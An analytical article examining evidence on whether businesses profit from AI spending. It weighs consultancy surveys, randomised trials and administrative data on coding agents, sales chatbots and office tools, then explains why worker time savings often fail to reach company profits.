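McKinsey, Bain, BCG, Deloitte and PwC all sell advice on how to use AI, and Gartner sells research and advice to executives who buy AI. Companies would have no reason to pay for this advice if AI were useless, or if they were all already earning high returns from it. The most profitable finding for an adviser is that AI works very well for the few companies that use it properly, while the rest are falling behind. McKinsey, BCG and Gartner all reported something close to that.

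The basic percentages in these surveys are probably honest counts of what people answered. Tinkoff and colleagues published an EBIT figure that was no better than the year before, which a firm bent on promoting AI would have been tempted to leave out. The surveys' explanations deserve more suspicion. McKinsey's account of what high performers do differently rests on 92 people who rated their own companies' success, and successful companies may have more money to spend on the practices McKinsey recommends.

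The university researchers aren't always disinterested either. Korst helped lead the previous Wharton survey, *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), while a partner at GBK, and Cheek, an MIT professor, also heads the institute that counted the S&P 500 projects. Yotzov and colleagues, who work mainly at universities and central banks, have the least to gain from any particular answer. Their finding about the past three years is also the most negative, but it describes the typical company, which doesn't have a multimillion-dollar token bill.

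## What gains do experiments and official records find?

Executives who tell a survey what AI has done for their company are partly guessing, because they can't observe how the company would have done without it. An experiment compares people who have the tool with people who don't. If researchers randomly assign who gets it, the two groups should be alike on average in skill, workload and enthusiasm, so a difference in results that is too large for chance can be attributed to the tool. Without random assignment, researchers can still compare companies or workers that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't, but this evidence is weaker because the adopters might have done better anyway.

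Researchers who use experiments or official records mostly count finished tasks, lines of code or sales. These counts leave out what the tokens cost, so a buyer still has to compare the gain with the AI bill to know whether it was worth the price.

### Coding agents

Programmers run up the largest token bills, and two large studies from 2026 follow them. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 and include the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

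Because the companies adopted these tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change in output at a company that had just adopted one with the change over the same months at companies that hadn't. If output rose 15 per cent at the first and 5 per cent at the others, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. The method works only if the timing of adoption had little to do with how well a company was already doing. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some companies than at others.

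They looked separately at agents and at simpler assistants, which suggest code to a programmer.

| Change after a company adopted the tool | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished issues and projects | No significant change | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out |

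A finance director would care most about the last row, because an issue counts as finished only when the code for it is in use, which makes it much closer to something a company can sell than a line of code is. Programmers with agents wrote considerably more code, but the companies didn't measurably finish more issues. We can't tell from the data whether the true effect is zero or a useful 5 per cent. Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain, and found no sign that they had.

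Chen and Stratton found that agents had no significant effect on employment at the companies. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in the total workforce, but a smaller cut could still save enough to pay for a lot of tokens.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found much larger effects on individual programmers. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, using their public activity and Microsoft's internal data on who used which tool. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. After adopting autocomplete and two kinds of agent, developers produced on average 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but put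 out only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

Taken at face value, these averages mean that developers wrote about thirteen times as much code per release as before. That strongly illustrates the claim by Palantir's Shyam Sankar that "more tokens means more slop". But 30 per cent more releases is a substantial gain, and each line of code an agent writes costs very little.

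The two studies differ so much on commits (20 per cent against 180 per cent) partly because they average over different people. Chen and Stratton include everyone at a company that bought the tool, even programmers who never opened it. Demirer and colleagues include only people who chose to use the tools, and add up the effects of three generations of tools. Developers may also adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would inflate the measured gain. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and their estimate for autocomplete could also be checked against a randomised trial of the same tool.

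They then checked whether new apps were finding users. The number of new apps had multiplied since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a milder rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps never attracted even a modest number of users. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that extra AI-written code had no value to users. But it doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is presumably much of what Karp's customers build.

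Both studies refute the idea that coding tokens produce nothing, and both give reasons to doubt that the extra code is worth as much as its volume suggests. But they compare having AI with not having it, while a company whose bill is growing out of control wants to know what the last tokens it bought added. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes the same limitation in the earlier field experiments. The finding in its title matters to buyers, who regularly have to decide whether to pay more for a higher-scoring model. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, and if a better test score doesn't mean that programmers finish more, many companies are paying for quality they can't use.

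### Sales and start-ups

Sales bring in money directly, unlike code, which is an intermediate product. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) reports seven randomised experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. The platform ran the experiments between September 2023 and June 2024, so the models were several generations older than today's. Sample sizes ranged from tens of thousands to tens of millions of shoppers or products.

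A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 per cent. Better interpretation of search queries and AI-written product descriptions typically added 2 to 3 per cent. The smallest effect, in advertising, was too small to detect. Shoppers didn't return more goods or give lower ratings, so the AI doesn't seem to have led them to make purchases they regretted. Fang and colleagues put the gain across the four uses with positive effects at about $5 per shopper a year.

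The comparison group in the chatbot experiment had no live help before buying, so a retailer that already employs people to answer shoppers' questions shouldn't expect the same 16 per cent gain. The platform's managers had also picked the uses they thought most promising. One of the paper's authors worked for the platform and two others consulted for it, although a randomized experiment this large is less open to wishful thinking than a survey.

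The $5 is based on what shoppers spent, and the platform keeps only part of that. If it keeps a tenth, it gets 50 cents per shopper. A chatbot reply that takes 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.5 cents at the current list price of GPT-6.2 Sol, so 50 cents would pay for about 33 replies. If the average shopper needs fewer than that in a year, the platform's share more than covers the cost of the tokens. The real margin and token counts may be quite different, and the platform also had to pay people to build and maintain the system.

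The largest effect on company revenue comes from an experiment that gave companies information about using AI rather than AI itself. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied 515 fast-growing start-ups. The start-ups were in a three-month online accelerator, a training programme for young companies, according to Nielsen in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. The researchers told a randomly chosen group how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. That group found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest.

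The gains were largest among the top tenth, so the revenue figure is a poor guide to how a typical start-up did. As with Anthropic's retention figure, a few very large increases can raise the overall number while most of the group gains nothing. Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, but the start-ups needed no more labour than the comparison group and sought 39.5 per cent less outside investment, so it is less likely that their growth came from extra spending.

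Because the comparison group could use AI too, the experiment measured the value of knowing where to apply it. This is good evidence for Karp's milder argument, that "the implementation is where the value is". It also suggests that some companies can improve their implementation and benefit from it with information alone, without buying an application layer.

### The first experiments

Supporters of AI companies still cite the large percentages from studies published in 2023. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang set writing tasks for 453 professionals and gave half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time on average and produced better writing. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server, and those with GitHub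 Copilot finished 55.8 per cent faster. Most of the researchers in the Copilot study worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot. Both experiments used short, self-contained tasks that suit a language model, so they show what AI can do under good conditions but don't measure how much it adds in an ordinary week of work.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found a smaller gain in real customer service. The study followed support staff at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. In the later version of the paper, which covers 5,172 people, access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent. The 2023 version had put the gain at 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices and less skilled staff. The best and most experienced staff became only slightly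 faster and the quality of their work fell slightly, so an employer who gave the assistant only to them might well conclude that it was paying for nothing.

Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company ran randomised trials of a coding assistant as part of their normal business. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, pools the results for 4,867 developers. Those who used the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The plausible range runs from about 6 to 46 per cent, so the trials show that the assistant helped but give only a rough estimate of how much. The assistant suggested code as people typed and used far fewer tokens than an agent does.

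The evidence on general office work is similar. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) quotes the abstract of a six-month experiment with 6,000 workers in several industries. Half of them received an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent three hours less on email each week, a fall of 25 per cent, and seemed to finish documents moderately faster, but they spent as long in meetings as before. Averaged over everyone offered the tool, whether or not they used it, the saving on email was 1.4 hours a week. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on product development at the consumer goods company P&G. Among the 776 professionals who took part, AI cut the time for a task by 16.4 per cent for people working alone and 12.7 per cent for teams, according to Gradient Flow's *New Data Reveals Why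 Most Gen-AI Pilots Fail*.

Each randomised trial that found a clear gain refutes "no value" for the task it tested. Together, these trials cover writing, programming, email, product development and sales, so the gains aren't limited to one kind of work. The trials can't refute the claim that the average buyer loses money, because the companies and tasks weren't a representative sample.

### METR's slowdown and its sequel

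METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in 2025. Its study had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had an average of five years' experience on these projects. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

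Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. But the developers thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, an average error of about 40 percentage points. This is a strong reason to be careful with surveys in which people report that AI has made them more productive, including McKinsey's, in which 80 per cent of respondents said so. People seem to be poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI, even for work they know very well.

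The slowdown itself is weaker evidence for Karp because the study tested sixteen experts on code they had known for years, the people AI is least likely to help, and the models it used are now long out of date. METR ran another study in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

In its report on the second experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for returning developers, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4 per cent reduction, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Both intervals include zero. An independent analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a speedup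 of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they had held back some tasks, since any task they submitted might have to be done without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI.

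This can badly distort a trial. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.75 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would cut the total time from 80 hours to 42, or by nearly half. If the developer kept the two long tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 5 per cent. The real distortion is unknown and may be much smaller, since most developers and most tasks weren't affected.

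A second problem was that developers running several agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

Still, the refusals suggest that some developers value AI, because those who turned METR down gave up $50 an hour of their own, whereas an employee who uses tokens spends the employer's money. Some of them may just find programming with AI more pleasant, which is perhaps worth nothing to an employer. One developer who did take part compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

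### Pay, hours and national productivity

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official records of pay and working hours in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Users saved an average of 3 per cent of their time, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

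A later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reached the same conclusion with a wider margin. It ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent, and found none even among intensive users or at workplaces that had invested heavily in AI. The latest version, retitled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), has the same margin. It uses answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and follows pay until December 2024. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19 per cent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Their pay and hours didn't change measurably either.

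Employers could still have gained from the chatbots while pay stayed flat, because an employer keeps the whole gain when someone gets more done for the same salary. Flat hours are harder to reconcile with a benefit. Employers were paying for as much labour as before, so any benefit had to come from more or better work in the same time. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't use the Danish data to check whether it did, because the company accounts available to them stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

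Even with a margin of 2 per cent, Humlum and Vestergaard could miss an effect worth twice the price of a chatbot. An office worker who costs $50 an hour and works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks costs $92,000 a year, and 2 per cent of that is $1,840. Anthropic's Enterprise customers pay less than $900 a year for the average employee who doesn't write code.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings did rise in occupations more exposed to language models, with little effect on unemployment. But an occupation can be exposed to AI even if most of its workers don't use it, and its pay can rise for other reasons. The Danish study, which compares users with similar non-users, is better evidence of the tools' own effect.

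Studies of companies' own productivity and profits mostly concern AI other than generative AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI reached most businesses. Companies that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable at first and gained later. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, August 2026) reported that investment in AI raises productivity, and traced the gains to employees with AI skills who build up lasting knowledge inside the company. That finding doesn't show what companies gain from paying AI labs for tokens.

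National statistics provide even less of an answer. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), research on AI's effect on whole economies relies mainly on models instead of recorded output. It cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts may miss gains in quality or time saved. Humlum and Vestergaard report one of the best-known forecasts, in which the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used). That would come to about 0.7 per cent over ten years. The forecast comes from a model and was published in 2025, so it doesn't measure what agents did in 2026.

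The amounts are also too small to find in national figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $80 billion at the end of October, while the world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year. If Anthropic's customers gained twice what they paid, their $160 billion gain would be less than 0.2 per cent of world output, which would be hard to distinguish from no gain at all. A weak or strong year for productivity therefore can't show whether Karp is right.

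### What a saved hour is worth

The experiments measure time, so comparing their results with the invoices requires putting a dollar value on an hour of work. An office worker's time might cost $50 an hour and a programmer's $100, the midpoint of the two rates METR paid its developers. At 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, each works about 153 hours in an average month.

In the email experiment, workers who were offered the tool saved 1.4 hours a week on average, or about 5.4 hours a month. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $268 a month. The average non-coding user on Anthropic's Enterprise plan costs at most $75 a month, which leaves $193. For programmers, a deliberately high estimate of the bill is $1,500 a month, Uber's cap on spending for each coding tool.

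| Worker and measured saving | Hours saved a month | Value | AI bill | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker offered the email tool (1.4 hours a week) | 5.4 | $268 | $75 | $193 |
| Office worker who used it (3 hours a week) | 11.5 | $575 | $75 | $500 |
| Programmer, METR's new recruits (4% of time) | 6.1 | $613 | $1,500 | −$887 |
| Programmer, METR's returning developers (18% of time) | 27.6 | $2,760 | $1,500 | $1,260 |

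For office workers, the tokens pay for themselves even if most of the saved time is wasted. An employer who offers everybody the tool breaks even if 28 per cent of the saved time becomes useful work. With the 3 per cent time saving that Danish workers reported, worth about $230 a month at the same rate, the employer breaks even if a third of the saved time does. That looks achievable, since 85 per cent of the Danish users said they spent the saved time on other parts of their job. However, neither figure comes from the tools that companies buy today, and a newer agent may save more time but also cost more.

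The results look even better in customer support, where staff who resolve 15 per cent more issues per hour can do the same work in 13 per cent less time, or about 20 fewer hours a month. At $20 an hour, that saves $400 per person each month, enough to buy nearly 27,000 AI replies at 1.5 cents each, or 174 for every hour worked that month. The employer gets this saving only if it has more customers to serve or pays for fewer hours.

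The sums for programmers are much less certain. A programmer who spends the full $1,500 has to save 15 hours a month, or about 10 per cent of working time, before the employer gains anything. METR's estimate for returning developers is well above this threshold and its estimate for new recruits is below it, but the margins of error are wide enough to include both a profit and a loss. The new recruits might have saved 15 per cent of their time, worth $2,300 a month, or lost 9 per cent of it, which would cost the employer $1,380 on top of the token bill. The table also overstates the value of any saving because it treats the whole month as coding. If half the month goes on meetings and email, that value halves.

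A lower bill would change the answer. At $200 a month, the new recruits' 4 per cent gain would be worth three times the cost, so an employer can't judge coding agents from a productivity figure alone.

By the same arithmetic, the best company-level study, by Chen and Stratton, can't show whether companies make or lose money on agents. A programmer at $100 an hour costs about $184,000 a year, and AI spending at Uber's limit adds $18,000. If extra output is worth what it costs to produce now, a company spending that much needs about 10 per cent more output to break even. Chen and Stratton rule out a gain above 12 per cent for the average company that adopted agents. An average company spending at the limit could therefore have gained at most about $4,000 per programmer, or lost the whole $18,000. If it spent $150 a month instead, it would break even with 1 per cent more output, which is far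 too small a change for Chen and Stratton to detect.

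## Why do workers' gains often fail to reach company profits?

In experiments, AI saves many workers time, yet most companies can't see the benefit in their profits. Some of the saved time never becomes extra output, because a slower stage of the work holds everything up, somebody has to fix the AI's mistakes, or nobody uses the free time for more work. Other gains are real but go to customers, arrive years later, or go unnoticed because managers never measured performance before adopting AI.

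### A faster step in a slow process

Suppose a piece of software takes 100 days to deliver, including 25 days of writing code. If AI halves the coding time, delivery takes 87.5 days. The same team can then deliver at most about 14 per cent more software (100 ÷ 87.5 = 1.143), even though its programmers code twice as fast.

The 25 per cent figure is realistic. In its *Technology Report* (2025), Bain estimated that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35 per cent of the time from first idea to product launch. At 35 per cent, halving the time spent on coding and testing would let the team deliver about 21 per cent more.

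In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast:

Time needed = 1 − *p* + *p*/*s*

Increase in output = 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) − 1

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 to show why adding processors can speed up a program only by a limited amount. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work done with AI. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, but the rest of the work takes as long as before. If coding is a quarter of the work, a model that wrote perfect code instantly would raise output by only a third. However, The Week (2026) reports that AI can cut delivery time by 50 per cent or more in some of the services that Indian IT companies sell. By the formula, this is possible only where AI speeds up at least half of the work.

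The 14 per cent is a maximum because it assumes that programmers who finish early can help with everything else. If a separate team checks the code and is already at capacity, output doesn't rise at all. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that this has happened in software, where the bottleneck has moved from writing code to checking it, so faster tasks can slow the whole process down. In the simplest model of a queue, if a reviewer can check ten changes a week and receives eight, at irregular intervals, the average change takes 1/(10 − 8), or half a week, to get through. If AI raises the number arriving to 9.5, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two weeks. A 19 per cent increase in the reviewer's work makes the average change take four times as long.

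Demirer and colleagues, who found that a large increase in code produced only 30 per cent more releases, also estimated how well extra code can replace human effort at the next stage. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which means that code is a very poor substitute. If code and human effort start with equal weight in the standard formula for combining them, doubling the code alone raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it by 26 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, so a company could keep buying coding tokens long after they had stopped adding much.

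### Checking and repair

AI can also create work for other people. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look finished but lack the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40 per cent of the 1,150 American desk workers surveyed had received workslop in the past month, and that each instance took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

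The researchers estimate that workslop costs $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. That is about $74 a month per person across the whole staff, almost exactly the upper limit on the average cost of a non-coding user on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. If the estimate is right, workslop roughly doubles the cost of giving office staff AI.

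The estimate probably overstates how much time AI added. People were recalling how long they had spent on documents that annoyed them, and Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees wrote bad memos and slide decks long before AI, so some of those two hours would have been lost without it. But the survey does capture the time colleagues lose when a sender saves time by using AI. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them will record the sender's saving and may miss the colleague's loss.

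Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, found that workers lost nearly 40 per cent of the time AI saved them to correcting, rewriting and double-checking its output. ERP Today's *Workday Research Finds AI Productivity Gains Are Lost to Rework* reports that the survey covered 3,200 employees and business leaders, and that only 14 per cent of workers consistently gained overall from using AI. Since workers kept about 60 per cent of the saved time on average, the two results are compatible only if "consistently" is defined strictly. In a larger survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, described in the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks.

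Rework on this scale wouldn't by itself make office tokens unprofitable. The workers in the email experiment saved time worth about $268 a month. Losing 40 per cent of that to rework would leave about $161, still more than twice the $75 bill.

The most detailed recent figures on programmers come from Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which uses records from 22,000 developers. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

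| Change from low to high AI use | Faros' figure |
|---|---|
| Epics (large features) completed per developer | +66% |
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Median time a code change spends in review | +442% |
| Code changes merged without any review | +31% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Lines deleted relative to lines added | +861% |

Median review time rose more than fivefold, as the queue model would predict for reviewers who were already close to their limit. Deleted code also rose. Developers may be throwing away bad AI code soon after accepting it, or they may finally have time to replace old systems. Faros admits that it can't tell which from its data.

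Faros concludes that bugs are rising faster than output, but its own figures are mixed. There were about 7 per cent fewer bugs for each large feature, but 29 per cent more for each code change. Faros also reports that incidents, meaning failures in live systems, more than tripled per code change. Yet it found that monthly incidents rose 58 per cent while developers merged 16 per cent more changes, which would suggest a rise of about a third. The measures may come from different companies, because Faros reports a result if as few as six supplied data. It also has no comparison group, so its figures include the effects of anything else that changed at these companies over two years. The longer wait for review is believable, but the tripling of incidents needs better evidence.

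### Saved time that nobody uses

An hour saved becomes profit only if the company sells more, hires less or buys less. If AI saves each of a department's 100 office workers 3.8 per cent of their time, it frees the equivalent of 3.8 full-time jobs. At $92,000 a year per worker, that time is worth about $350,000. At $75 a month per person, the AI costs $90,000 a year. If the department keeps the same staff, produces the same work and spends the same on suppliers, the company is $90,000 worse off, even though every employee saves time. If two people leave and the department manages without replacing them, the company is $94,000 better off.

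The 3.8 per cent figure comes from *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026). Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked separately how AI had changed the time a task took and the amount of it workers got done. The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, which is practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

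The correlation between time saved and change in output is probably too low, because people guess badly at both and random errors hide a real relationship. Oddly, 36 per cent of users also reported producing less than before they had AI. Still, if saved time usually became extra output, the data should show some sign of it despite the errors. The leisure has value too, but it benefits employees at their employer's expense.

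In Humlum and Vestergaard's study, most Danish workers said they put the time AI saved them into other tasks, but some of those tasks exist only because of AI. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new work, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. This work included reviewing AI output and writing policies on AI use. An employee can spend all day on such work without adding to sales.

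Losses from rework and slack compound. If rework reduces the $268 saving to $161 and half of what remains turns into slack, the employer gets about $80 for the $75 it spends. Either loss alone would still leave a clear gain, but together they leave only about $5, which a finance director would struggle to see in the accounts.

### Gains that go to customers

A company can make good use of all the time AI saves and still earn no more, because its customers demand lower prices. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG threatened to replace its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, unless the auditor cut its fee significantly to reflect the expected savings from AI. The Hans India's *KPMG Pushes Auditor for Lower Fees* puts the resulting cut at 14 per cent.

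In a hypothetical audit with a fee of $1.1 million, AI saves the auditor $160,000 in labour and costs $10,000 in tokens, creating $150,000 of value. If the client then negotiates the fee down by 14 per cent, or $154,000, the auditor ends up $4,000 worse off than the year before. The auditor could truthfully report that AI had not raised its profit, but it would be wrong to stop buying tokens, because without them it would have had to accept the lower fee at its old costs or lose the client.

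The same thing seems to be happening in India's IT industry, which writes and maintains software for companies around the world. The Tribune quotes an April 2026 brokerage report forecasting that prices will fall by 3.5 per cent as clients demand a share of the efficiency gains on existing contracts. The Deccan Herald gives an estimate that AI reduces revenue from traditional services by 2 to 3 per cent a year. HFS Research notes that Infosys, one of the largest of these companies, signed $3.6 billion of large deals in a quarter, up from $3.2 billion in the previous quarter, but still lowered its revenue forecast for the year. Analysts attribute such gaps between new deals and revenue partly to customers renegotiating their contracts. Weak demand is also hurting these companies, so AI can't explain all of the pressure on prices.

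Competition is likely to erode a company's gains quickly when every rival can buy the same model at the same list price. Surveys of profits then understate what tokens are worth, because customers receive some of the benefit. KPMG, for example, got a cheaper audit because its auditor used AI, and that saving would not appear as a return on KPMG's own tokens.

### Costs first, benefits later

In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve" in companies that adopt a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computers. To benefit from it, a company has to retrain people, reorganise work and build new systems. These changes create a lasting asset, but the company records most of the spending as an ordinary expense. Measured productivity therefore understates actual productivity at first and overstates it later, when the company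 uses the asset missing from its accounts.

A hypothetical company might see these results:

| | Tokens and reorganisation | Benefit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | −$2.0 million |
| Year 2 | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Year 3 | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | +$0.5 million |

A company surveyed at the end of the first year would have lost most of its money, and after two years it would still be behind. When Karp spoke, most businesses had been spending heavily on agents for less than a year. Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of such a dip in Denmark, where by late 2024 employers had paid for training, integration and oversight, but pay and hours had not measurably changed.

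Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives three reasons to expect a dip in software teams' productivity. Developers spend time learning the tools, they spend time checking the output (the "verification tax"), and testing and approval have to catch up with the greater volume of code. Google warns that managers often mistake the dip for failure and cut the funding.

They may also be right to cut it. A project that will never pay off looks the same in its first year as one that will. Google sells AI models, so it benefits when disappointed customers keep buying. Its chart of the curve shows "eventual exponential growth", but Google concedes that nobody can predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last. If the problem were mainly inexperience, results should improve with practice. But Faros found a larger increase in bugs per developer in its 2026 data (54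 per cent) than in its 2025 data (9 per cent), though the two samples cover different companies. A company can protect itself by deciding in advance what should improve and by when.

Google points out that the effect of AI is hard to measure without an understanding of "before", and many companies never recorded how they were performing before they adopted it. Last year's figures alone aren't enough, because sales also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A company can get a fair comparison by giving the tools to half of its teams a few months before the rest, which costs little but has to be done at the start. A missing baseline hides losses as well as gains, so it is no reason to assume that the unmeasured return is positive.

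### Does Karp's remedy follow?

Karp argues that value comes from connecting models to a company's data and work processes. The bottleneck formula supports this. If coding is a quarter of the work and AI doubles its speed, output rises by 14 per cent. Extending that doubling to half of the work raises output by 33 per cent, as much as if coding took no time. A company that already codes quickly therefore has more to gain from using AI in planning, testing and release than from buying a faster coding tool.

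Bain found that some companies get 25 to 30 per cent more productivity when they redesign the whole process around AI, compared with about 10 per cent from basic coding assistants. Google likewise attributes the greatest returns to clear workflows and good internal systems rather than to the tools themselves. Surveys by other consultancies also link redesigned workflows to higher profits.

This correlation doesn't prove that redesign causes the gains. Well-run companies are more likely to reorganise successfully and also more likely to prosper without AI. Success with AI may also pay for the redesign rather than result from it, as may be true of McKinsey's high performers. The evidence also conflicts on whether companies with good foundations gain more from AI. *DORA 2025*, Harvey's (2025) summary of Google's research on software teams, describes AI as an amplifier, which implies that strong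 teams gain the most. But Faros found that quality fell just as much at companies with strong engineering practices. Google used surveys and Faros used system records, but neither randomly assigned companies to redesign their work.

Even if redesign does cause the gains, a company may not need a product like Palantir's to do it. Bain's own examples are Goldman Sachs and Netflix. Goldman did its own integration, building AI into its internal development platform and tuning it on the bank's code and documents. Netflix largely changed its procedures, moving testing and quality checks earlier so that new code wouldn't wait for them. To justify buying an application layer, Karp would have to show that customers who buy one do better, after paying for both the software and the tokens, than similar companies that do the work themselves.

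Such a product could reduce some of the losses more than others. A model with access to the right records should make fewer mistakes, which would reduce rework, and software that automates approvals could relieve a bottleneck. But it can't make a manager use the hours it frees, and it can't stop customers from demanding lower prices, especially if competitors buy the same product. Integration also costs money before it brings any in, so it may deepen the initial dip.

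### Will better models make integration unnecessary?

Vellante describes two camps in the argument Karp stirred up. One expects the frontier labs to dominate business software because their models are improving, and getting cheaper to use, too fast for anyone else to keep up. The other thinks the labs don't know how companies work and don't have their trust, so most of the value will lie in software that holds each company's own context.

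The case for the labs is that much of today's integration work exists to make up for weak models. Someone has to find the right documents, write software to connect the systems and check each step because the model can't be relied on to do it. A more capable agent could do all of this itself. The results from Demirer and colleagues give this limited support. Releases rose by 10 per cent with autocomplete, 20 per cent when agents working alongside the developer were added, and 30 per cent when agents working on their own were added too. But the bottleneck between writing code and releasing it didn't loosen. Releases rose a quarter as much as commits with autocomplete alone, and only a sixth as much with all three kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues expect that whether it loosens in future will depend partly on whether models write code that needs less review or take over later stages of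 the work.

However, some obstacles don't depend on the model's ability. An agent can't use records it has no permission to open, or learn a rule that an employee knows but hasn't written down. A regulated company may need a named person to approve the result, however good it is. So far, better models haven't reliably led to more finished work, as the field data on higher-scoring coding models showed.

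The gap that Bain found between companies that redesigned their work and those that only bought assistants should narrow with each generation of models if better models replace integration, and widen if they need integration to be useful. Bain's figures date from 2025 and Faros' data end in March 2026, before the current models came out, so neither can settle the question. Until better evidence arrives, a company has good reason to clear its review queue and give its agents access to the data they need, since both would help in either case. It has less reason to sign a long contract for integration that next year's model might do by itself.

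## If tokens were valuable, would sellers charge a share of the gains?

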